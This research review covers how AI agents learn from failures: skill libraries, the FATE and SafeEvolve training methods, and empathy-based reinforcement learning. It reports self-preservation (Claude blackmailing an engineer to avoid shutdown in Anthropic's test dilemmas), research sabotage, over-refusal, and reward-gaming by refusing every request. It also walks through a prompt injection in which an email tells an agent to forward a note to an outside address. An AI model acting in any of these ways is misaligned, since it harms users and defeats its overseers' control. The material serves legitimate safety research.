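Most of the reduction in harm came from editing and removing skills according to their usefulness, without safety labels, which cut the number of harmful tasks from 32 to 12. Using safety information cut it to 6, but the agent then completed far fewer tasks. With SecureClaw, the agent completed 29 more tasks than with SafeEvolve, and only one more task was harmful. On these results, a developer would have little reason to prefer SafeEvolve to simpler rules.

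An agent's memory can also track risks to a particular user. *PerMemSafe* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in cases where a response is safe in general but would harm someone in the user's situation. Even the strongest agent was safe only about half the time. A memory designed to infer such risks improved safety by 23.8% over earlier designs without making the agent less helpful.

Just telling an agent to be careful with its memory helps less. When Shao and colleagues told the 480-billion-parameter coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

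### Checking a skill before storing it

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists systems that check a new skill by running it in a sandbox, asking another model to review it, proving that it obeys formal rules, or having a person approve it. Other systems judge a skill by how useful it proves later, but *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) warns that this can let in a harmful skill before enough evidence accumulates.

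In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without checks on new skills over five rounds of computer tasks. Without checks, the success rate rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, then fell to 50% as the skill library grew to 179 skills. With checks, it rose to 72% with only 37 skills. The most valuable check tested the agent on separate tasks with and without the new skill. Omitting this check lowered the final score by ten percentage points.

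The 72% comes from the same 50 tasks that supplied the skills, so it probably overstates the benefit. On a different set of 200 short tasks, the checked library scored 69.0% and the unchecked one 65.5%. These figures measure task success rather than safety. A skill that saves time by skipping confirmations could pass the trial, so a safety check needs trials in which skipping a confirmation does harm.

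Checking is especially important for tools because their flaws may not show in the agent's reasoning. One agent in *SEABench* wrote a tool that removed private details only when the agent asked it to. Das and colleagues built a monitor that looked for signs of danger in Kimi K2.5's reasoning. The monitor caught about 90% of harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools or skills.

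### Retesting after each update

Even if every skill passes its own check, the collection can be harmful, so developers also need to test the whole agent after an update. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before each change goes live and keeping earlier versions to return to. They did not test this procedure, but their customer-service agent's behaviour collapsed within ten rounds, so a monthly test could have missed the change for weeks.

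Testing an update is of little use if developers can't undo it. When Shang and colleagues removed eight harmful skills from the unchecked library, the agent's success rate regained only about 2 of the 12 percentage points it had lost, because the agent had written other skills while those eight were in use. Removing those later skills as well brought the total recovery to less than 7 points. Developers should therefore save a copy of the whole library before each update, so they can restore it if the agent fails a safety test.

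## Training a language model on its own failed attempts

A lesson stored as text helps only if the model can use it, and small models sometimes become more likely to repeat a mistake after seeing it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated tool calls and on repairing Python programs. After a model saw one of its calls fail, the probability of that call, among a fixed set of possible calls, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of this effect.

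Developers can instead train the lesson into the model's weights, so the agent doesn't have to look it up or interpret it. To do so, they must turn the record of a failed attempt into an example of what to do.

### Failures as bad examples

The simplest training method, supervised fine-tuning, makes a model more likely to repeat the actions in its training examples. If an example shows an agent forwarding a private note to a stranger, the model learns to forward private notes. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on its own failed attempts. The model then complied with 75.0% of harmful requests, up from 71.9%.

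In an early solution, *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned agents on both successful and failed attempts, adding a few words to each to mark it as a success or a failure. For new tasks, the model is given the words that marked success. The method improved results in mathematics and question answering.

Another solution is to train the model on pairs of attempts, making the good one more probable relative to the bad one. The most useful bad attempts are near misses. An attempt that crashes on the first command teaches the model very little, but one where the agent writes a correct report and then emails it to the wrong person differs from a good attempt only in the mistake. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that during one critical phase of training, an extra negative example could improve a model's accuracy ten times as much as an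 extra positive one.

Attempts that nearly succeed are rare in ordinary logs, so Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, trained a second agent, the "failure agent", to produce them. The main agent learned to prefer successful attempts to these near misses, which improved its performance on several benchmarks. However, a near miss helps only if there is a good attempt to compare it with, because a failure alone, like a robot's record of collisions, doesn't show what the agent should have done.

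### Why a safety reward favours refusal

An agent could try to find the right action itself through reinforcement learning, with a reward for being safe. But refusing is nearly always safe, so if the reward counts only safety, an agent can score well by refusing everything. Suppose an agent receives 90 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. It refuses the harmful ones and carries out the rest, but leaks private data twice, so 98 of its 100 outcomes are safe. An agent that refused all 100 requests would get a higher reward, even though it would complete none of the harmless ones.

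Safety training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied an existing method, AgentAlign, to a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. The model's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 35.0 to 2.9 out of 100, but the share of ordinary tool-using tasks it completed also fell, from 44.3% to 18.6%.

### How FATE repairs a failure

Yin and colleagues propose FATE (failure-trajectory evolution), in which the model writes corrected versions of its own failed attempts and a verifier checks them before the model learns from them. The failed attempts include the situations that the model's errors lead to. Expert demonstrations leave out these situations, where the errors of a model trained to copy experts compound.

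The tasks come from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. In AgentDojo, the user's request is legitimate, but something the agent reads while working on it, such as an email, contains an attacker's instructions. This is called a prompt injection. In AgentHarm, the request itself is harmful. The agent trains on one set of tasks and is tested on another.

Each round begins with the current model attempting the training tasks. The verifier gives every attempt four scores between 0 and 1:

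- Security is high if the agent ignored malicious or unauthorised instructions.
- Utility is high if it did the legitimate task.
- Over-refusal control is high if it did not refuse unnecessarily.
- Trajectory control is high if its tool calls were valid and it changed nothing it had no permission to change.

An attempt counts as a failure if it falls short on any of these measures. In one example, a user asks the agent to find the newest message from a travel coordinator and add the flight's arrival time to a project note. The message ends with an instruction to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares that email and never updates the note. It scores 0 for security, 0.25 for utility, 1 for over-refusal control and 0.4 for trajectory control.

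The same model then receives the task, its failed attempt and the verifier's feedback, and writes eight possible repairs. FATE doesn't trust them. It resets the software to its starting state, carries out each repair and scores the result again. Suppose three of the repairs for the travel note turn out like this:

| Repair | Security | Utility | Over-refusal control | Trajectory control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
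| Refuse the whole task | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Add the arrival time but not the date, and send nothing | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Add the time and date, but also copy the attacker's address into the note | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

FATE first discards repairs that are useless, evasive or invalid. For a legitimate task under attack, a repair must score at least 0.6 for utility and at least 0.7 for both over-refusal control and trajectory control. The refusal fails two of these tests despite its perfect security score.

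FATE then discards any repair that another one beats, meaning that the other is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. Here neither of the remaining repairs beats the other, because leaving out the date is safer and including it is more useful. FATE therefore keeps both in the Pareto front, the set of repairs that no other repair beats.

To choose between them, FATE combines the four scores z into one number:

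r = sum of w × z − λ × largest value of w × (1 − z)

The weights w for an attacked task are 0.35 for security, 0.30 for utility, 0.15 for over-refusal control and 0.20 for trajectory control. The second term is a penalty for the worst weighted shortfall, so a repair can't make up for one serious failing by doing very well elsewhere. With λ = 1 as an illustration, the repair that leaves out the date scores:

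r = (0.35 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 0.9) − 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.92 − 0.06 = 0.86

The repair that copies the attacker's address scores 0.77 − 0.21 = 0.56, so FATE is more likely to use the other repair for training. For harmful requests, security has a weight of 0.45 and utility only 0.10.

There is no minimum score for security, so a repair that is useful but unsafe can pass the first filter. If all eight repairs have the same flaw, one of them may become a training example. The requirement for trajectory control catches some unsafe repairs, such as one that sends an unauthorised email, but a minimum security score would be simple to add.

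The model next goes through supervised fine-tuning on 2,048 selected repairs, followed by reinforcement learning. In this second stage it writes eight new repairs for each failure, and FATE scores every one without discarding any. What counts is how each compares with its group:

advantage = r − average r of the group

For the three repairs above, treated as one group, the refusal has r = 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 and the average is 0.56. The advantages are:

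- +0.30 for leaving out the date
- 0.00 for copying the attacker's address
- −0.31 for refusing

Training makes the first of these actions more likely and refusal less likely. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once. If all the repairs in a group are equally bad, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them, so a weak model may make no progress on a hard failure.

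The whole procedure then repeats, since the updated model makes different mistakes. Yin and colleagues ran two rounds in most experiments.

Throughout training, the model is given the failed attempt and the verifier's feedback when it writes a repair. It has neither when it is tested on a new task, so a good test result means that practice at correcting mistakes also helped the model avoid them.

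### What FATE achieved

The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on the test tasks. *Reflexion* gives the model written notes on its past failures. The tool filter limits the agent to the tools its task needs, and the injection detector checks what the agent reads for attackers' instructions.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests complied with | Harmful requests properly refused |
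|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.812 | 0.132 | 0.719 | 0.156 |
| Tool filter | 0.552 | 0.312 | – | – |
| Injection detector | 0.604 | 0.348 | – | – |
| *Reflexion* | 0.674 | 0.236 | 0.281 | 0.719 |
| FATE | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 | 0.812 |

FATE cuts successful attacks by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% compared with the untrained model, though Yin and colleagues describe these as improvements over strong baselines. The tool filter reduced the rate of successful attacks to 0.552, and FATE's rate is only about 2% lower than that. FATE's advantage over the best alternative is larger for completed tasks (0.392 against 0.348) and much larger for harmful compliance, which was 56% lower than with *Reflexion*.

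FATE also raised the share of harmless tasks the model completed from 74.2% to 83.6%, and unnecessary refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. Yin and colleagues saw similar gains in four other model families and in Qwen3 models of six sizes. But an agent that obeys more than half of attackers is not safe to let use someone's email unsupervised. Even the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, followed the attacker's instructions in 38.4% of attacks after training.

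They also replaced or removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed:

| What Qwen3-8B learned from | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its failures, copied directly | 0.834 | 0.108 | 0.750 |
| Its own repairs, without re-scoring | 0.621 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| The repairs with the highest security score | 0.552 | 0.286 | 0.141 |
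| Repairs by a stronger model | 0.568 | 0.344 | 0.172 |
| Selected repairs, without reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.361 | 0.172 |
| Full method | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 |

Without re-scoring, the model still got about 70% of the reduction in attacks and 74% of the reduction in harmful compliance, so it could evidently correct many of its mistakes once they were pointed out. Re-scoring, which checks the repairs, brought the rest of the improvement. These figures are open to some doubt, though, because they match the results for a version with re-scoring but a quarter of the usual verifier budget to three decimal places on every measure, which is unlikely for two different experiments.

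Selecting for security alone produced an agent that still completed twice as many tasks under attack as the untrained model, so it had not learned to refuse everything. But it completed about a quarter fewer than the agent trained with the full method and was no safer.

The model's own repairs worked better than those of a stronger model. Yin and colleagues argue that a model's own repairs stay close to the mistakes it makes. Gao and colleagues got their best results from a teacher's actions. But their teacher was the same model with extra advice, so its actions would also have been close to what the student might do.

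The trained model also judged other agents' attempts in ATBench. It recognised unsafe attempts with an F1 of 79.5 (out of 100), ahead of GPT-5.4's 76.7, and identified the source of the risk 49.2% of the time. The comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B before training, so we can't tell how much of this ability came from FATE.

FATE can be no better than its verifier. If the verifier misses a subtle leak, training may teach the model to leak. In these benchmarks, software can check whether an email was sent or a note changed, but most offices have no such checks. Using more repairs per failure also has diminishing returns. Going from one repair to eight lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.638 to 0.540, while going to sixteen lowered it only to 0.532.

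### SafeEvolve: training the model and its instructions together

*SafeEvolve* (a different system from the skill safeguard of the same name in *Practice Makes Unsafe*) learns safety skills from an agent's attempts before changing the model. A stronger model reads the results and proposes a change to one part of the agent's safety instructions or skills. SafeEvolve runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the change, and keeps the change only if the average reward improves without a loss of safety, usefulness or valid tool use. In one run, the skill collection grew from 26 to 47.

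The model then trains with these skills in front of it. It first copies attempts that passed the safety and usefulness checks, which teaches it how to apply a skill and when to ignore one. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that depends on the kind of task. If U is a score for completing the task and S a score for safety, the reward is:

- U for an ordinary task
- S for a harmful request
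- aU + bS + cUS for a legitimate task that contains an attack

The last term counts only when the agent is both safe and useful. For example, if a = 0.3, b = 0.3 and c = 0.4, an agent that stops work when it notices an attack earns 0.3, as does one that finishes the task but obeys the attacker. An agent that ignores the attack and finishes the task earns 1.

Each model made 256 attempts per update for 200 updates, or 51,200 attempts in all. Training on that many attempts is possible only where failures have little consequence, and SafeEvolve used small simulated environments written by language models.

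Mao and colleagues tested each part separately on two models. The harmful and benign scores come from AgentHarm and measure how far the agent carried out harmful and harmless requests, respectively. The other two columns are percentages from AgentDojo.

| Model and method | Harmful score | Benign score | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 56.5 | 83.1 | 2.4 | 59.8 |
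| Qwen3.5-4B, reinforcement learning only | 63.8 | 85.3 | 1.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, skills only | 16.8 | 77.5 | 0.9 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, skills and training | 12.3 | 71.3 | 0.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 35.0 | 43.6 | 13.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning only | 57.1 | 63.2 | 9.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, skills only | 15.2 | 50.5 | 2.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, skills and training | 15.5 | 63.4 | 2.4 | 60.8 |

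Most of the improvement in safety came from the written skills. Training the newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, made it a little safer but less helpful with harmless requests, and its score on those requests ended nearly 12 points below where it began. Training did not make the older Qwen3-4B safer, but it did make the agent considerably more useful, perhaps because it had been worse at applying the skills. Skills developed with Qwen3.5-4B barely helped when Mao and colleagues gave them to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which fits what Gumaan found in models of that size.

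Reinforcement learning alone made both models more willing to carry out harmful requests, even though the reward for those tasks depended entirely on safety. So rewarding safety and usefulness doesn't guarantee either. Mao and colleagues attribute this to unstable guidance from the verifier's rewards. FATE and SafeEvolve both start with supervised fine-tuning on checked attempts, which gives reinforcement learning some good behaviour to build on.

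The two methods' results on AgentDojo can't be compared. Attackers succeeded 81.2% of the time against the untrained model in one experiment and 2.4% in the other, so the tests must have differed in much more than the model.

### Do repaired failures teach a general lesson?

The agents trained with FATE faced new tasks, but these came from the same two benchmarks as their training tasks. Developers want what an agent learns about a forwarded travel note to help it handle very different dangers.

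Newer methods try to build this breadth into the training data. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) has a teacher model turn each failed attempt into several examples set in related situations. The teacher is instructed to explain the procedure, including how to recover from an ineffective action, without revealing the answer to the original task. *AgentDoG2* (2026) turns failures into corrected demonstrations without running the software again, fine-tunes the model on them, and then attacks the updated model in new ways to find failures for the next round. Not rerunning the software saves the work of building environments, but it means the method lacks FATE's check that a repair works when the agent carries it out.

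*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, summarized in its title. Its agents learned by updating memories, skills or other software around the model, while the model's weights stayed fixed. This setting is harder than FATE's because the agents started with nothing stored, learned only from failed attempts and never saw the verifier's feedback.

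The most detailed evidence on how well safety training generalizes to new situations comes from Anthropic. Its earlier research put models in fictional dilemmas where doing something unethical would help them reach a goal. In one, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates how to stop such behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. It concludes that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely involved tools.

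The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, using only responses in which the assistant had behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma using extra instructions to think about its values, which they removed before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new set it was more likely to explain why. Training on the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

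Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Developers who train this way can stop the test from detecting a problem they haven't fixed.

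Training worked better with a very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant therefore has no tools to misuse and nothing of its own at stake. With just 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of these conversations, the model did as well on the dilemmas as it had with 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. It also did better on an audit covering a wider range of behaviour.

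The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each response to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The model therefore needed good reasons to learn from as well as a changed situation.

Anthropic improved results further by training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the tools were of no use in them.

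These results suggest a weakness in FATE, which has the model return only the corrected actions and their results. Its repairs therefore resemble the examples that lowered misbehaviour to 15% more than those that lowered it to 3%. Adding an explanation to each repair would be easy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained agents on explanations of why an expert's action was better, and the agents improved only when the explanations drew on observed outcomes. FATE already has the outcomes it would need, because it carries out every repair.

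What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if their documents described different principles. The same repaired failure might therefore teach one model to protect private data and another only to distrust email footers.

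Training aimed at a specific failure can also work in situations it wasn't developed for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

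Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic still considered the problem unsolved. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that their methods reduced a known failure in new settings, because a model's character must also guide it in situations that no benchmark covers.

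## Judging harm to others by what has harmed the agent itself

An agent can also apply a lesson beyond the situation it came from by using it to judge harm to others. A robot that has fallen down a staircase has learned that the top step is dangerous. If it is about to push past a person standing there, it can predict what would happen to itself in that person's place. It then doesn't need a rule about people on staircases or the experience of knocking someone down.

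This would help designers, who can't list every way a machine might harm those around it. Someone who rewards a robot for cleaning a room may not think to add that it shouldn't vacuum the cat, an example given by Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. The idea depends on three assumptions:

- Similar bodies: what damages the agent also damages the other. Falls, for instance, harm most robots and animals.
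- Similar harms: the agent has already suffered the harm in question, or something close to it.
- Known positions: the agent knows where the other is and can work out what the world would look like from there.

### Swapping places

Bussmann and colleagues built the idea into a deep Q-network called Empathic DQN, which has two value networks. The first, Q, learns from the agent's own rewards in the usual way. The second, Q_emp, also takes the other agent into account and is used to choose actions.

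After each step, the agent constructs a swapped state, in which it and the other have traded places. It uses the value its own network Q gives to the best action in that state as an estimate of how well things are going for the other. In an earlier method, from *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent also ran its own network from another player's position, but did so to infer that player's goal.

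The second network learns from a weighted average of the two values:

target for Q_emp(s,a) = b × (r + γ max Q(s′,a′)) + (1 − b) × γ max Q(swapped s′,a′)

The selfishness weight b ranges from 0, where the agent considers only the other, to 1, where it considers only itself.

Suppose a robot can save time by driving through the spot where a person is standing. For the robot alone, the target is 10. In the swapped state its network predicts −20, because other machines have knocked it over in similar positions. With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the target is:

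0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−20) = 5 − 9 = −4

Suppose waiting is worth 6 to the robot and the person's position is then worth 5. The target for waiting is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.25, so the robot waits. It would drive on only if b were above about 0.85.

Both terms of the target use Q, the selfish network. The agent therefore considers how its next action will affect someone else, but values its own future as if it will act selfishly from then on. This is enough to stop it from running somebody over, but gives it little reason to set off towards a person who needs help ten steps away, because the first nine steps don't improve that person's situation.

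### A cat to avoid and batteries to share

In the first test, a simulated robot shared a small room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in working order, for up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. If the cat harmed the robot, the attempt ended and the robot earned nothing more. If the robot harmed the cat, the cat disappeared and the robot received no penalty.

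A selfish robot had a reason to harm the cat, since the cat was the only danger in the room. Robots with lower selfishness weights harmed it less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, partly because the cat remained a danger. They eventually learned to survive without harming it. A robot with an ordinary network and a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also harmed it less. This penalty is simpler than Empathic DQN, but it requires the designer to anticipate the harm, which Empathic DQN does not.

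The second test put a robot and a human, who again moved at random, among nine batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1.0, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 and leaves the human nothing. If the robot takes five and the human takes four, they earn 4.0 and 3.4, which is more in total. The robot can learn from its own collecting that an extra battery is worth less to someone who already has more of them.

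Bussmann and colleagues measured how equally the two shared the rewards:

equality = 2 × (the smaller total) / (the sum of both totals)

Equality is 0 if the robot takes everything and 0.92 for the five-four split. It was highest with b = 0.5. At b = 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at b = 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human. Both tests used five runs per setting in very simple worlds, and Bussmann and colleagues present them only as a proof of concept.

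### Self-imagination with random rewards

Empathic DQN judges another's position by how good it would be for the agent's own task. A robot whose task is to reach a charging station will judge a person near the station to be well off. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, try to avoid this by using values that don't depend on any particular task.

Their agent has 30 imaginary reward functions, each of which assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every combination of state and action. The agent keeps a separate table of values Q_i for each function R_i and updates all 30 after every real step:

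Q_i(s,a) ← the larger of Q_i(s,a) and R_i(s,a) + γ max Q_i(s′,a′)

Only the rewards are imaginary. What follows from each action comes from the agent's own experience.

The average of these values over many random functions measures how many options a state leaves open. An agent stuck in one square can choose only among the six random rewards for its six actions there, and the best of six averages 0.86. An agent that can move among 30 squares has 180 rewards to choose from, and the best of those averages 0.99. With the discount of 0.99 that Tong and colleagues used, collecting the best reward at every step gives the stuck agent a total of about 86 and the free one up to 99.

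The values serve two purposes. One is a penalty for lost options, which compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step and counts only the values that fall:

penalty = average over i of the drop from Q_i(s, nothing) to Q_i(s,a), or 0 if there is no drop

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues for penalising lost options because people may later want the agent to do other tasks in the same place. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing at the current step, which keeps the agent from being penalised repeatedly for one action. Comparing with the start of the attempt could penalise the agent for changes it did not cause.

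The other purpose is a bonus for improving somebody else's position. The agent applies the same tables from the other's place and averages the changes, including any that are negative. The full reward is:

total = (task reward − p × penalty + h × bonus) / ((p + h)/2)

Here p and h are weights. In a made-up example with p = h = 10 and only three functions, breaking a large jar changes the agent's own values by −6, +2 and −3, so the penalty is (6 + 0 + 3)/3 = 3. If the jar is empty, the total is about −3. If breaking it frees a person whose values rise by 12, 14 and 10, the bonus is 12 and the total is about 9. The agent should therefore break the jar only when someone is inside.

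### Learning from the vat

Tong and colleagues based their test on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, earning 1 for arriving and losing 0.01 per step. It can move in four directions, do nothing, or smash every vat next to it. The task reward gives no information about vats or people.

The agent can walk into a vat itself, and if it does, it stays trapped until the attempt ends. This experience lets it value freeing someone else. After being trapped, it has a record that no action gets it out of a vat, so its tables give that position a low value. When it applies the tables from a trapped person's position, it gets the same low value, and a higher one once the vat is broken. An agent that had always avoided vats would have no such record.

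The next table shows what each part of the reward contributed in six layouts, averaged over the last 100 training attempts. With only the task reward, the method is an ordinary deep Q-network.

| Layout | Measure | Task reward only | With penalty | With bonus | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the direct route | Vats left intact | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Occupied vat on the direct route | People rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
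| Occupied vat off the route ("SideHuman") | People rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| C-shaped layout, nobody trapped | Vats left intact | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
| C-shaped layout, one person trapped | People rescued | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Rescue requiring a detour around other vats | People rescued | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

When the occupied vat was in its way, the ordinary network rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because smashing the vat opened a shortcut to the goal. A rescue is therefore evidence of concern only if the agent has to give something up to make it. In SideHuman, where the agent had to leave its route, the rescue rate rose from 0.0% with the task reward to 99.8% with the full reward. The bonus accounts for all of this increase. The penalty alone prevented rescues, even where the ordinary network had made them as a side effect of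 taking the shortcut.

With the penalty, the agent almost always avoided breaking the single vat when nobody was trapped. In the C-shaped layout, it still broke a third of the vats on average. Tong and colleagues nevertheless count the method as avoiding side effects in every layout, and they show an example run in the C-shaped layout where the agent breaks none.

Empathic DQN did fairly well when the occupied vat was close to the agent's route and poorly when a rescue needed a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is too weak. Its target calculation is probably part of the reason, since it gives no credit for the steps that lead towards a rescue. The newer method adds the bonus to the reward, so ordinary Q-learning passes the bonus's value back to those steps.

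The agent could still get trapped in all of these comparisons. The mechanism makes it plausible that the experience of being trapped is necessary, but testing this would require an otherwise identical agent that had never been inside a vat.

The update rule is also a weakness for safety because it keeps the larger of two numbers, so an estimate never falls. This does no harm in this grid, where each action always has the same result. But if crossing a road were safe nine times in ten, the table would keep the estimate from the best crossing, and an accident would not lower it.

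### Recognising harm without acting on it

An agent that recognises another's distress won't necessarily do anything about it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested this with simulated agents that had to keep their energy near a healthy level. One agent had access to food, and the other depended on the first for it. The first agent didn't learn to share when it could only see its partner's energy. It did learn to share when half of the partner's deviation from the healthy level counted as its own. Agents with this coupling that couldn't see the partner's energy fed the partner indiscriminately, while agents that could see it fed the partner when it was hungry.

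In a further experiment, the agent could see only an outward expression of its partner's energy, which it learned to read by practising on its own expressions. On a grid where the agent had to carry food to its partner, the pair lasted about 350 steps when the agent only read the expressions and up to about 2,800 when it also shared the partner's need. Oddly, the pair still lasted 1,628 steps when the agent shared that need without having been trained to read the expressions. Yoshida and Man leave this result for further study.

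*Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes an agent that learned to rescue another by drawing on its own injuries. When the agent hit a dangerous object, its controls failed, so that a command to go right might move it left. It treated the gap between its expected and actual positions as pain, and turned red. After 100 rounds of training, it had linked the sight of red with its own pain. When it later saw a second agent turn red, the same internal signal became active, and it learned to press a switch that let the other agent reach safety. This removes the need to swap positions, but only because both agents suffer the same injury and show it in the same colour.

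An agent that cares about others can also be exploited by those who don't care about it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cooperate score 3 each and two who defect score 1 each, while a lone defector scores 5 and its partner 0. If an agent weighs both players' scores equally, as Empathic DQN does with b = 0.5, then against a partner who always defects it values cooperating at (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 and defecting at (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so it keeps cooperating and scoring 0. In the paper's simulations, agents kept cooperating when both had strong concern for each other, but an agent whose strong concern was not returned was systematically exploited.

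### When others are not like the agent

Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that others may have different needs from the agent. A robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not benefit from being plugged in, and two people can disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious. They argue that some harms, such as gross physical stress, are common to many kinds of agent, and that an agent could learn which of its rewards to extend to whom. It might also consider only negative rewards, so that it would avoid doing to others what it would not want done to itself, without imposing on them what it enjoys. For other differences, they suggest combining this approach with methods that infer what others want.

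In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) answer the objection by changing what the agent imagines. Someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand another person's pleasure in liquorice by imagining it as chocolate. EMOTE trains a network to alter the other agent's state just enough that the agent's own best action there matches what the other did. If the agent collects green pellets and the other collects red ones, the network swaps the colours. In games where the agent could score points by harming the other, it did so less often than a selfish agent. In another game, though, the network sometimes redrew a button as a pellet. The other agent had no use for the button but kept walking towards a door behind it.

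Tong and colleagues reply that random rewards don't assume a shared task. That deals with different goals, but it still assumes that more options are better for everyone. A stair gate reduces a toddler's options, so an agent that judged by options alone might open the gate.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) is the most recent test of the objection. Its agents learn to predict their own rewards and use those predictions to judge what they see happen to others. In the game Clean Up, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. When two of the five valued apples twice as much as the rest, the poorest agent was still better off if the agents judged each other by their own values than if they knew each other's true rewards. For example, with a rule that penalised inequality, the poorest earned 224 instead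 of 117.

This is weaker support than it looks, because even the agents that knew the true rewards didn't take the difference in values into account, and agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show what happens when a wrong assumption about somebody's needs changes what an agent does. Apples were also good for everyone in the game, so a more demanding test would include something that is good for one agent and harmful to another.

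### Harms the agent cannot suffer

A robot that doesn't breathe loses no reward when it sprays bleach in a closed room, and swapping places with the person in the room will not reveal the danger to the robot. A coding agent that deletes a user's photos loses nothing of its own. Mohamed and colleagues make the general point that an agent's model of its own reward won't cover others' rewards if those come from different events, or from events the agent can't observe.

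Bussmann and colleagues propose letting others signal when they have received a large negative reward, so that the agent can learn where its empathy fails. The agent still learns of a harm only after the first person has suffered it. That may be acceptable for an unpleasant noise but not for poisonous fumes, where designers would need a fixed rule or a record of an earlier accident.

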